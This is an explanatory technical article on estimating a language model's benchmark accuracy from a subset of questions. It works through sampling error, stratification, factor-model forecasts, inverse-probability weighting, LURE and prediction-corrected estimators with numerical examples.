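# Choosing which benchmark questions to ask next: adaptive sampling to estimate a model's accuracy under a budget

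## The estimation problem and what a random sample achieves

Adaptive sampling estimates a language model's score on a benchmark by asking only some of the questions and using the answers so far to help choose the next one. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to thousands. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has about 12,000 questions. An evaluator who asks only a few hundred of them has to estimate how many the model would answer correctly on the full set.

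Evaluators accept that inference because full runs are expensive. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that running Humanity's Last Exam on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,200, the most for any model it had evaluated. The version of the benchmark introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 expert-written questions. More recently, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reported an average cost of $6.24 per task for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, across the firm's nine-part Intelligence Index. At that rate 10,000 tasks would cost $62,400 and 400 tasks about $2,500. The index includes office projects that can run to 500 turns, so plain questions should cost less. Repeating each run raises the total further. The 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, and *AI evals are becoming the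 new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that doing each run eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

The N questions of a benchmark form the question bank. For a given model, let z(j) be 1 if the model answers question j correctly and 0 if it does not. The model's accuracy is the average over the whole bank:

θ = [z(1) + z(2) + … + z(N)] / N

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) treats the bank as a fixed, finite population and each z(j) as a fixed number that the evaluator does not know until they ask question j. The only randomness is then in which questions the evaluator chooses. The budget n is the number of questions they can ask, or the total they can spend if questions differ in price.

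Adaptive sampling chooses questions in a loop. The evaluator picks question j with selection probability q(j), sends it to the model and marks the answer. They then update their forecast of how the model would do on the rest of the bank and use it to pick the next question. The loop ends when the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough. Uniform sampling gives every remaining question the same chance at each step. Because the answers don't affect the choice, the evaluator can draw all the questions beforehand and send them at once. Uniform sampling is also the baseline that a more complex method has to beat. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares ten other methods with the plain average of a random sample.

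### The error of a sample mean

Suppose a bank holds 10,000 questions. A model has a 95% chance of correctly answering each of 6,000 easier questions and a 50% chance on each of the other 4,000. Its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 77%. For the calculations, assume it gets exactly 5,700 of the easier questions and 2,000 of the harder ones right, so θ = 0.77.

Draw one question at random. Its score is 1 with chance θ and 0 otherwise, which gives it a mean of θ and a variance of θ(1 − θ), or 0.1771 in the example. The sample mean, written θ̂, adds up n such scores and divides by n. Averaged over all the samples that the evaluator might have drawn, it equals θ, so it has no bias. If the evaluator puts each question back before the next draw, the scores are independent and their variances add. The standard error, the typical distance between θ̂ and θ, is then

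SE = √[ θ(1 − θ) / n ]

An evaluator who asks each question at most once does slightly better. Drawing a question that the model gets right leaves fewer such questions in the bank, so the scores are negatively correlated. To find out by how much, imagine drawing all N questions. The mean would be exactly θ, with no variance at all, so the N variances of θ(1 − θ) and the N(N − 1) covariances between pairs must cancel. Each covariance is therefore −θ(1 − θ)/(N − 1). Putting that into the variance of a mean of n draws gives

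SE = √[ θ(1 − θ) / n × (N − n) / (N − 1) ]

The extra factor is the finite-population correction, which is close to 1 − n/N. An accuracy estimate from a sample of 5% of the bank should have about 5% less variance than the simple formula implies. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), a study of how to spend a limited number of human ratings, found reductions of 4.77 to 5.13% at that sampling fraction.

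Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% interval. For the example bank, in percentage points:

| Questions asked | Half-width, no correction | Half-width, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.2 | ±8.2 |
| 400 | ±4.1 | ±4.0 |
| 1,450 | ±2.2 | ±2.0 |
| 5,000 | ±1.2 | ±0.8 |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 | 0 |

Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes about four times as many questions, or somewhat fewer with the correction. Going from ±4 points to ±2 takes 1,701 questions in total by the simple formula and about 1,450 by the corrected one.

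Researchers disagree about the bottom row of the table. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deliberately leaves out the correction. He treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions, and wants to measure the skill behind the score. On that view, a model that has answered the entire bank still has an error of ±0.8 points, because the question writers might have written other questions. Wu and colleagues object that curated benchmarks often deliberately include adversarial and edge cases and need not represent any wider population of user queries. Miller's target is arguably more interesting, since nobody deploys a model to answer a benchmark. But the finite bank is the right population for an evaluator who samples to save money, because that evaluator wants the score the full run would have given.

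The choice matters most for questions that come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. Miller adjusted for this grouping and found a standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. An evaluator who draws single questions uniformly from a fixed bank doesn't need this adjustment, because the error formula depends only on how they drew the questions. They would need it if they drew whole passages with all their questions.

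### Intervals and coverage

The evaluator does not know θ, so they compute the standard error from θ̂ and report the 95% interval θ̂ ± 1.96 SE. The true accuracy is fixed, but each random draw can give a different θ̂ and therefore a different interval. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain θ when the sampling is repeated, and 95% is the intended coverage. Wu and colleagues measured coverage on about 2,200 test models for which they already had every answer. They ran their procedure 100 times on each model with fresh random draws and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy.

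A 95% interval can contain the true accuracy much less than 95% of the time. The figure 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which describes a sample mean well only when the sample contains a fair number of both right and wrong answers. If a model with a true accuracy of 99% answers 50 questions, it gets all 50 right about 60% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval contains only 100%, so it misses the true accuracy. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true accuracy at most 40% of the time. This is a practical concern on older benchmarks, where strong models make few mistakes.

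### When the model's answers vary

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Accuracy could then mean the score on a single complete run, where all the answers are treated as fixed and the evaluator checks only some of them. It could also mean expected accuracy, which is the model's chance of answering each question correctly, averaged over the bank. Wu and colleagues use the single-run meaning. Artificial Analysis leans towards expected accuracy on its smaller test sets. It runs each of the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf, a document-reading benchmark, five times and scores all 500 attempts together, but it asks a model each of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience only once.

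On a large bank, the score of a complete run is close to the model's expected accuracy. If the 95% and 50% chances in the example describe run-to-run luck, that score varies around 77% with a standard deviation of only 0.36 points. The required sample size differs more, because estimating expected accuracy to within ±2 points takes about 1,625 questions instead of 1,450. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part between questions, because some are easier than others, and a part within questions, because the model's answers vary. In the example, these are 0.0486 and 0.1285. Asking every question in the bank would eliminate the error from the first part but not the second, so the finite-population correction applies only to the 0.0486.

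Repeating questions is a poor use of a tight budget. With 400 calls to the model, asking 400 different questions once gives a margin of error of ±4.1 points, while asking 200 questions twice gives ±4.6. Repeats make sense when the evaluator has run out of questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. A second answer to every question then cuts the variance by a third, and the total reduction can't exceed two thirds however many answers are added. Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature, which controls its randomness, just to make the answers repeatable. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can replace random variation in the answers to each question with larger differences between questions, which repeats cannot remove.

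### Three goals that call for different questions

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on cheaper evaluation. Some of the methods it covers estimate a model's full-benchmark score, some rank models or pick the best one, and some estimate an underlying ability. A question that is useful for one of these purposes can be a waste of money for another.

Every part of the bank counts toward a single model's accuracy in proportion to its size. In the example, the model gets 300 of the 6,000 easier questions wrong. An evaluator who skipped those 6,000 and assumed the model got them all right would report 80% accuracy instead of 77%, however carefully they measured the rest.

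Choosing the best of several models requires only the differences between their accuracies. Suppose a second model has an accuracy of 75%, and the two models disagree on a tenth of the bank. The stronger model alone gets 600 of these questions right, and the weaker one alone gets 400. If the evaluator draws a separate sample of 400 questions for each model, the 95% interval for the gap is ±5.8 points. Putting the same 400 questions to both narrows it to ±3.0, because a hard or easy draw now affects both models alike. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever practicable. The interval is still too wide to confirm a two-point lead. The 1,000 questions on which the models disagree are the useful ones for measuring the gap, if the evaluator can find them. Ranking models takes very little data when the gaps are large. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites an analysis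 of HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, in which using 100 to 200 times less computation left the order of the models nearly unchanged, although a hundredfold cut in a random sample would make the error of each score ten times as large.

Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, estimates a test-taker's hidden ability, written η, from their answers. The most informative questions for estimating η are usually those near the test-taker's own level, and they may not resemble the rest of the bank. A question that the model being tested has a 95% chance of getting right would seldom be worth asking for this purpose.

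### Stratified sampling and effective sample size

For accuracy, a random sample is easy to improve if the evaluator knows something about the questions beforehand. In stratified sampling they divide the bank into groups, draw at random within each group, and weight each group's mean by its share of the bank. With 400 questions and the two groups of the example, proportional shares are 240 easier questions and 160 harder ones. A uniform sample would also contain about 160 harder questions on average, but it could easily contain 140 or 180, and that accident alone would push the estimate up or down. Fixing the shares removes it. Only the variance inside the groups remains:

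0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.1285

That compares with 0.1771 for uniform sampling, and the interval shrinks from ±4.0 to ±3.4 points.

Effective sample size expresses such a gain as the number of uniformly sampled questions that would give the same precision. Wu and colleagues compute it as the budget times the variance under uniform sampling, divided by the variance under the method being evaluated. Here that is 400 × 0.1771 / 0.1285, or about 551. This slightly overstates the gain when the sample is a large part of the bank, because the finite-population correction further reduces the variance of uniform sampling without replacement as the sample grows. With the correction, 543 uniformly sampled questions would give the same precision.

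The evaluator can also give more of the budget to the group whose answers are harder to predict. The best split draws 158 questions from the easier group and 242 from the harder one, which narrows the interval to ±3.2 points and raises the effective sample size to about 650. The weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, so the extra questions from the harder group do not bias the estimate downward.

Groups in real data are less clear-cut, though the gains can be larger. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* binned items by an automatic score before asking people to rate a few. In one comparison with 100 ratings, splitting each original group into five bins reduced the mean squared error to 0.623 times its value without the bins. Ten bins did no better, at 0.640. Learning how to split the budget also takes data. In one case with a budget of 50 ratings, the smallest workable pilot used 20.

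The example assumed that the evaluator could tell the 6,000 questions from the 4,000 before asking any. With a real question bank, the evaluator has to predict how likely the new model is to answer each question correctly. These predictions are usually based on the model's first answers and a response matrix, which is a table of which earlier models answered which questions correctly.

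## Predicting the answers to questions not yet asked

The response matrix has a row for each earlier model and a column for each question. Each cell holds 1 or 0, or is blank if the result is unknown. Wu and colleagues built theirs from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of test results on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It covers about 4,400 models and 21,600 questions. They used the older half of the models as history and treated the newer half as new models to be tested.

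### Averages and regressions

The simplest prediction for a question is the share of earlier models that got it right. If 1,540 out of 2,200 did, the evaluator gives the new model a 70% chance. This share alone accounts for much of what can be predicted. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) hid a fifth of the known cells in a response matrix of 172 models and 217,268 questions, then tried to predict them. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Knowing a question's average improved the predictions more than knowing a model's average.

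But a question average gives every new model the same forecast. An evaluator can adjust that forecast for the model's general level using log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns back into a probability. A 70% chance has log-odds of 0.85, so a model one unit better than average has a chance of σ(1.85), or 86%, of answering correctly. The Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory, works this way, with one number for each model and one for each question. It reached an AUC of 0.83 on the hidden cells. Giving each model a separate level for each dataset raised the AUC to 0.87, so models differ in what they are good at.

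Truong and colleagues also scored a model on 50 questions and predicted its answers to 50 others. The Rasch model's predictions had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for the tested model's average score. The 0.5 is uninformative because an average assigns every question the same chance of a correct answer and so can't rank them.

Regression can account for differences in earlier models' strengths. If a new model resembles one earlier model on mathematics and another on creative writing, neither alone predicts its scores well across the whole bank, but a suitable mixture might. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's score on each question as a weighted combination of earlier models' scores on that question, and learns the weights from the answers so far. This gave more accurate final estimates than using the plain average of the earlier models. Adding more earlier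 models helped, and a random selection of them worked better than the same number of top scorers. The lowest scorers were the least useful.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicts a model's total score directly from its answers to a chosen subset of questions. Each earlier model supplies one data point. With 30 earlier models and 5% of a 10,000-question bank, the regression has to learn 500 weights from 30 points, and countless sets of weights would fit perfectly. Ridge regression chooses among them by penalising large weights. A variant called kernel ridge regression also takes account of pairs of questions, and it predicted scores better on benchmarks where answers are marked right or wrong. The approach predicted poorly when there were very few earlier models, and it tended to overrate the weakest new models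 and underrate the strongest. It also doesn't forecast the answer to each remaining question, and in adaptive sampling the evaluator needs those forecasts to decide what to ask next.

### The logistic factor model

Wu and colleagues describe each model by a vector u and each question by a vector v, both lists of k numbers. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(u·v), where u·v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

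Roughly, u represents the model's strengths and v represents the abilities needed to answer the question. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged, so the individual components have no fixed meaning and can't be labelled "mathematics" or "law".

To learn the vectors, a computer starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to reduce the total penalty

L = −Σ [ H log p + (1 − H) log(1 − p) ]

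where H is the recorded 0 or 1 and the sum runs only over the filled cells. Predicting 90% for a correct answer costs 0.11, and predicting 90% for a wrong one costs 2.30. Blank cells cost nothing, so the evaluator doesn't have to fill them in or discard incomplete rows. A further penalty pulls the numbers towards zero, which limits how closely they can follow chance patterns. Wu and colleagues chose its strength, and the value of k, by hiding some known cells and checking which settings predicted them best.

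The factor model beats averaging when columns are incomplete, meaning that only some models have answered a given question. If ten strong models tried one question and eight got it right, while ten weak models tried another and six got it right, the averages of 80% and 60% make the first question look easier. The factor model can use the other columns to estimate how far apart the two groups of models are, and may then estimate that the second question is easier.

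Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that just two components explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. At the level of single questions, it took up to 16 components to explain half of the variance in the five datasets that Fisch and colleagues used. A benchmark score averages over many questions, which presumably cancels most of the variation specific to each one.

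When a new model arrives, Wu and colleagues keep the question vectors fixed, so only the model's vector, u, is unknown. They give u a Gaussian prior with the mean and covariance of the earlier models' vectors. Before the first question, the best guess for u is therefore the average of those vectors, and the uncertainty matches their spread. The covariance also captures which strengths tend to occur together.

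### One update by hand

Suppose k = 2 and, for convenience, the components are called mathematics and law. Suppose also that the earlier models' vectors have a mean of (0, 1), a variance of 1 in each component and a covariance of 0.5, so models that were good at mathematics tended to be good at law. The evaluator asks a mathematics question with v = (1, 0). The predicted chance of a correct answer is σ(0) = 50%, and the model answers incorrectly.

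Wu and colleagues write û for the current best guess of u and Σ for its covariance matrix. After an answer z, which is 1 or 0, the update is

w = p(1 − p)

Σ_new = Σ − w(Σv)(Σv)ᵀ / (1 + w vᵀΣv)

û_new = û + (z − p) Σ_new v

Here w = 0.25, Σv = (1, 0.5) and vᵀΣv = 1, so the fraction is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 times the products of the entries of Σv. The variance for mathematics falls from 1 to 0.8, the variance for law from 1 to 0.95, and the covariance from 0.5 to 0.4. The surprise, z − p, is −0.5. Multiplying it by Σ_new v = (0.8, 0.4) moves the best guess from (0, 1) to (−0.4, 0.8). Every other forecast changes with it:

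| Unasked question | v | Before | After a wrong answer | After a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar mathematics question | (1, 0) | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Mathematics question that separates models more sharply | (2, 0) | 50% | 31% | 69% |
| Question needing both | (1, 1) | 73% | 60% | 83% |
| Law question | (0, 1) | 73% | 69% | 77% |

The forecast for the law question drops even though the evaluator hasn't asked about law. The drop comes entirely from the covariance. If mathematics and law had been unrelated among earlier models, the forecast would have stayed at 73%.

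This approximation is called a Laplace update. After a right-or-wrong answer, the true distribution of u is no longer exactly Gaussian, so Wu and colleagues replace the logarithm of its density with a quadratic curve around the current best guess. This makes the distribution Gaussian again and keeps each step to a few multiplications. The error is small in the example, where the update puts the mathematics component at −0.40 and an exact calculation puts it at −0.41.

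The formula for Σ_new does not contain z, so before asking a question, the evaluator can calculate how much it would reduce the uncertainty, whatever the answer turns out to be.

### A coin toss or a gap in knowledge

A forecast of 50% can mean two different things. Two questions illustrate this at the start of the example, where the mathematics component has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

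Question A has v = (4, 0). A model one standard deviation above the mean has a 98% chance of getting it right, and a model one standard deviation below has a 2% chance. The evaluator predicts 50% only because they don't yet know which sort of model they are testing. Question B has v = (0.1, 0), and the same two models have chances of 52.5% and 47.5%. Its outcome barely depends on mathematical strength, as might happen with a badly worded question.

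The variance of an answer splits accordingly:

Var(z) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The term E[p(1 − p)] is the variance due to chance, which would remain even if the evaluator knew u exactly. Var(p) is the variance due to uncertainty about the model. Both questions have a total variance of 0.25. For A, about 0.09 is due to chance and 0.16 to uncertainty about the model, most of which the evaluator could remove by asking other mathematics questions. For B, 0.249 is due to chance. The evaluator can find out whether the model answers B correctly only by asking B, and the result would provide very little information about the rest of the bank.

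Over a whole question bank, uncertainty about the model causes much more error in the predicted accuracy than randomness in individual answers. That randomness is independent across questions, so it largely cancels out, and in the earlier example it moves the expected 77% by only about 0.36 points. A mistake about the model shifts many forecasts in the same direction. If the evaluator overestimated the model's log-odds by 0.4 on every question, the predicted accuracy would be 82% instead of 77%, and underestimating by the same amount would give 72%.

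### Gaps in the response matrix

Real records of model scores are missing most of their entries. Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, which covered 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Merging near-duplicates and dropping rarely tested models and benchmarks raised this to 23.3%. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined Every Eval Ever, a community store of question-level results. It had results for only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

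Wu and colleagues tested how much history their method needs by randomly deleting cells from the table of earlier models' answers. With 12 to 42% of the cells left, it still clearly outperformed the best simpler method they tested. With 0.1% left, it usually kept a small lead but fell slightly behind at the two largest budgets, probably because it relied too heavily on poorly estimated question vectors. Even a small lead is remarkable with so little data. On a bank of 9,500 questions with 2,200 earlier models, 0.1% amounts to about two recorded answers per question, and roughly one question in nine has none.

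Random deletion is an easy test, though, because it scatters the blanks evenly and leaves most models linked by shared questions, either directly or through other models. Public records have large empty blocks because most evaluations cover popular models and popular benchmarks. If no chain of shared questions links two groups of models, a table of right and wrong answers can't show which group is stronger. A question with a 60% success rate could be a hard one that strong models tried or an easy one that weak models tried.

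Helm and colleagues use the text of the answers as well as the marks. Their method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can then compare two models' answers to similar questions, even if the models never saw the same one, and predict a new model's benchmark score from the scores of models that answer in similar ways. They tested it on 18 tasks from HELM. With one question asked per task, its average error was 13.7 points, against 29.2 for the score on that question alone. With eight questions per task, the score on those questions had the smaller error, 9.2 points against 10.9, and a method combining the two reduced it to 7.3. Data from earlier models helps most when the evaluator has very few answers from the new one. The method needs stored responses, which many leaderboards don't publish, and it predicts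 scores on whole benchmarks rather than results on single questions.

### Starting without a response matrix

A newly written benchmark has no past results, but the wording of a question still gives the evaluator some information about how hard it is.

Truong and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to turn each question into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from the embedding. They put a short description of the dataset before each question so that one formula could serve all 22 datasets. The predicted difficulties forecast models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated from the answers to each question. An evaluator can use the formula on a new question without first collecting answers to it, but fitting the formula requires answers to other questions from older benchmarks. Truong and colleagues have published difficulty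 values for 22 HELM datasets.

A question's text can also help identify the skills needed to answer it. *Scales++* (2025) selects questions by their cognitive demands, without using any earlier answers to the benchmark. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates several fine-grained abilities for each model on one benchmark and uses them to predict its answers on another. Across six pairings of benchmarks, the mean AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

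Some benchmarks come with difficulty labels from people. MATH sorts its problems into five levels, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has ratings from experts. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that these labels mainly reflect what humans find hard, which may differ from what language models find hard. It also describes a cheaper approach, in which a language model judges which of two questions is harder and a statistical model turns many of these judgements into a difficulty scale.

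Asking a model whether it expects to get each question right is not much use for predicting whether it will. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models on six benchmarks. For seven model-benchmark pairs, they asked the model 20 times per question and compared its own confidence with the consensus of all the models. The consensus predicted whether the model would be right better than its own confidence did in six cases, and equally well in the seventh. For GPT-4o on mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.63 for its own confidence and 0.74 for the consensus. The seven pairs involved only five models, several of them old by 2026, but the wider set of 20, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also showed no sign of models knowing their own particular strengths.

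The consensus could serve as a rough difficulty estimate for a new benchmark without anyone marking answers. It is weakest on questions on which the models disagree, where the evaluator most needs help. On a general-knowledge test adapted from SQuAD, a reading benchmark, shared confidence and shared performance had a correlation of 0.59 across questions. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed.

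Overconfidence is well documented, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), but it can be corrected. If a model says 90% and is right 70% of the time, the evaluator can learn that from the first few dozen answers and scale down its later confidence estimates. Confidence that doesn't distinguish the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong is a bigger problem, because scaling can't fix it. Training can help, but in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), models that learned to predict their own accuracy on questions close to the training data did not easily carry the skill over to MMLU-Pro. Asking for a prediction can also take about as much computation as asking the question. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often worked out the mathematics problem when asked only whether they could solve it.

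The same lack of history can affect the model's side of the prediction. A typical earlier model is a poor first guess for u if the new one is much larger, and Wu and colleagues suggest using facts such as its size or family instead. Truong and colleagues tried something similar, using 67 models whose training computation they could establish to fit a formula that predicts ability from the logarithm of that computation. For models and questions not used in the fitting, the AUC was 0.82. That figure probably overstates how well the formula predicts a model's ability, since question difficulty accounts for so much of any AUC on this kind of data. A few real answers from the new model would soon improve on the formula's estimate.

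## Correcting the estimate when some questions are picked more often

Once the evaluator has a forecast for every question, they can use uncertainty sampling, which means asking more of the questions whose outcome is in doubt. The sample then has too many hard questions, so its share of right answers underestimates the model's accuracy on the full benchmark.

### The bias of a plain average

One common rule picks each question in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of its outcome. In the example bank, suppose the evaluator correctly forecasts a 95% chance on each of the 6,000 easier questions and 50% on each of the 4,000 harder ones. An easier question then scores 0.218 and a harder one 0.5. The easier group's scores add up to 1,308 and the harder group's to 2,000, so about 60% of the picks come from a group that makes up 40% of the bank. The expected share of right answers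 is

0.395 × 0.95 + 0.605 × 0.50 = 0.678

or about 68%, when the model's accuracy is 77%. Asking more questions doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number. With 400 questions, the usual 95% interval would contain 77% in about 2% of samples.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, saw this bias when they tested an image classifier mostly on pictures it was unsure about. The plain average clearly overstated the classifier's error. The same problem affects rankings. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), methods that did not correct for adaptive sampling had worse coverage as the sampling became more adaptive.

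### Weighting by selection probability

The evaluator chose the selection probabilities, so they know exactly how overrepresented each question is. Inverse-probability weighting uses this to undo the distortion. If the evaluator draws question j with probability q(j), they record z(j)/(N q(j)) instead of z(j). Averaged over all the questions they might have drawn, this is

Σ q(j) × z(j) / (N q(j)) = Σ z(j) / N = θ

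The selection probabilities cancel, so the weighted score has no bias whatever they are, as long as none is zero.

In the example, each harder question is 1.51 times as likely to come up as under uniform sampling, which gives it a weight of 0.66. Each easier question has a weight of 1.52. In a typical sample of 400, the model gets 150 of the 158 easier questions right and 121 of the 242 harder ones. The plain average is 271/400, or 68%. The weighted average is (150 × 1.52 + 121 × 0.66)/400, or 77%.

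Survey statisticians use a closely related method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each score by the probability that the item ends up in the sample at all. According to *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026), the papers the estimator is named after already treated this weighting as classical. The estimator suits stratified sampling, as in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), where a question's probability of inclusion is the number of questions drawn from its group divided by the size of the group. In a fully adaptive procedure, the probability of inclusion depends on what the evaluator would have asked if earlier answers had been different, so they can't calculate it without answers they never collected. Adaptive methods instead use the selection probability at each step, which the evaluator does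 know.

Removing the bias can make the estimate less precise. With 400 draws from the example bank, the weighted share of right answers has a 95% margin of error of ±6.2 points, compared with ±4.1 for uniform sampling. Most right answers come from easier questions, each of which now counts 1.52 times, so the estimate is sensitive to how many easier questions are drawn. Drawing twelve more than expected would raise it by 3.3 points.

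The evaluator could instead weight the wrong answers and subtract the result from 100%. With the same draws and weights, the half-width falls to ±3.5 points. Drawing twelve extra easier questions now shifts the estimate by only 0.8 points, because the model rarely gets them wrong. Under uniform sampling, it makes no difference whether the evaluator counts right or wrong answers.

### Asking each question only once

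So far, the evaluator has put each question back after drawing it. Most evaluators would rather not ask the same question twice, but sampling without replacement makes the estimate biased if they keep the simple weights. Suppose a bank has two questions, A and B, and a model gets A right and B wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. The evaluator asks both in random order. The first pick has a probability of 1/2, so its weight is 1/(2 × 1/2) = 1. The second pick is certain, so its weight is 1/(2 × 1) = 1/2. If A comes first, the weighted average is (1 + 0)/2, or 50%. If B comes first, it is (0 + 1/2)/2, or 25%. The estimate averages 37.5% over the two orders, below the true 50%, even though the evaluator has seen every answer.

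The weights fail because a later pick can only represent the questions that are still unasked. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, corrected this by adding back the scores already seen. At each step, their estimate is the sum of those scores divided by N, plus the weighted score of the new question. This is unbiased at every step, but averaging the steps equally gives too much influence to early questions, whose scores enter all the later estimates. In the two-question bank, the result is 75% if A comes first and 25% if B does. These average to the correct 50%, but an evaluator who has seen both answers should get 50% in either order.

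Their improved version, LURE (the levelled unbiased risk estimator), gives the later steps slightly more influence to even this out. It multiplies the score from step t by

v = 1 + (N − n)/(N − t) × [ 1/((N − t + 1) q) − 1 ]

where n is the budget and q is the probability with which the evaluator picked that question from the N − t + 1 still unasked. LURE is the average of these weighted scores.

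Under uniform sampling, q is 1/(N − t + 1), so the square bracket is zero, every weight is 1, and the estimate is the ordinary sample mean. If the budget covers the entire bank, N − n is zero, so the weights are again 1 and the estimate equals the true accuracy. The two-question bank now gives 50% in either order. For the first of 400 picks from the example bank, the weight is 0.68 for a harder question and 1.50 for an easier one, close to the 0.66 and 1.52 for sampling with replacement.

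### Active testing and active surrogate estimators

Farquhar and his co-authors were studying how to choose training data. Kossen and colleagues applied LURE to choosing test data, which they called active testing. They already had the classifier's outputs and had to pay people to label the pictures, whereas a benchmark comes with an answer key and the evaluator pays for the model's answers. The same mathematics applies because in both cases the score on an item is unknown until someone pays for the missing label or answer.

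In active testing, a second model, called a surrogate, predicts how badly the classifier will do on each picture, and the evaluator is more likely to pick pictures with a higher predicted loss. This matched the precision of uniform sampling with about a quarter as many labels on the simpler image collections and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked for a language model ten times its size. The surrogate stayed fixed, so it had to process each question only once.

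A year after *Active Testing*, much of the same team stopped using weights. In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) argued that a weight based on a poor early forecast stays in the estimate even after the forecasts improve. Noise in individual labels also directly affects a weighted average. Weighting requires the evaluator to pick items at random with known probabilities, so the evaluator can't simply choose the most informative one.

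An active surrogate estimator uses the answers only to improve the surrogate. The final estimate is the surrogate's average prediction over the whole pool, so the evaluator can choose items however they like. On a benchmark, the evaluator would update their forecasts after each answer and finally report the average forecast over all the questions.

The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the surrogate. In one test, Kossen and his co-authors trained a digit classifier on data without any sevens and tested it on data that included them. After the first label, they traced nearly all the error to imperfect training of the surrogate. Only 0.03% came from the type of model they chose, and even less from the finite size of the pool. The surrogate estimate beat LURE as long as they kept retraining the surrogate on the new labels, but both methods did badly without retraining.

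When the test pictures resembled the training pictures, Kossen and colleagues never updated the surrogate, yet its predictions gave a better estimate than LURE did with up to 50 labels. Because that estimate used none of the labels, they could not have corrected it if the surrogate had been wrong. On a benchmark, further answers would correct overoptimistic forecasts only if the evaluator's forecasting model could learn from them.

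### The prediction-corrected estimate

Wu and colleagues use forecasts for the whole bank and then correct them with weighted answers. Let p(j) be the current forecast for question j, and p̄ the average forecast over the bank. When the evaluator picks question i and sees the result, they compute

φ = p̄ + [z(i) − p(i)] / (N q(i))

and the prediction-corrected estimate θ̂ is the average of φ over the n steps. The numerator is the surprise: how much better or worse the model did than forecast. Dividing by N q(i) makes one surprise stand in for all the questions the evaluator did not ask.

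The estimate is unbiased even if the forecasts are bad. Before a pick, the earlier answers have already fixed the forecasts and the selection probabilities, so the only random element is which question comes up. The average correction is

Σ q(j) × [z(j) − p(j)] / (N q(j)) = Σ [z(j) − p(j)] / N = θ − p̄

Adding p̄ gives θ. This holds at every step, whatever happened before, so it also holds for the average of all the steps. The proof does not require the factor model to be correct or the questions to represent any wider population.

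The correction requires the evaluator to use the forecast made before seeing the answer. In the earlier example with mathematics and law, the forecast for a mathematics question was 50% before the model got it wrong, and 40% for a similar one afterwards. The surprise is therefore −0.5. Using the updated forecast would shrink it to −0.4, because that forecast already partly reflects the wrong answer.

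In the example bank, p̄ is 77%. For a harder question, the correction is 0.5 × 0.66 = +0.33 if the model answers correctly and −0.33 if it doesn't. For an easier question, the correction is +0.08 for a right answer and −1.44 for a wrong one. A single φ can therefore be negative or greater than 1, so only the average over many steps is a sensible estimate of accuracy.

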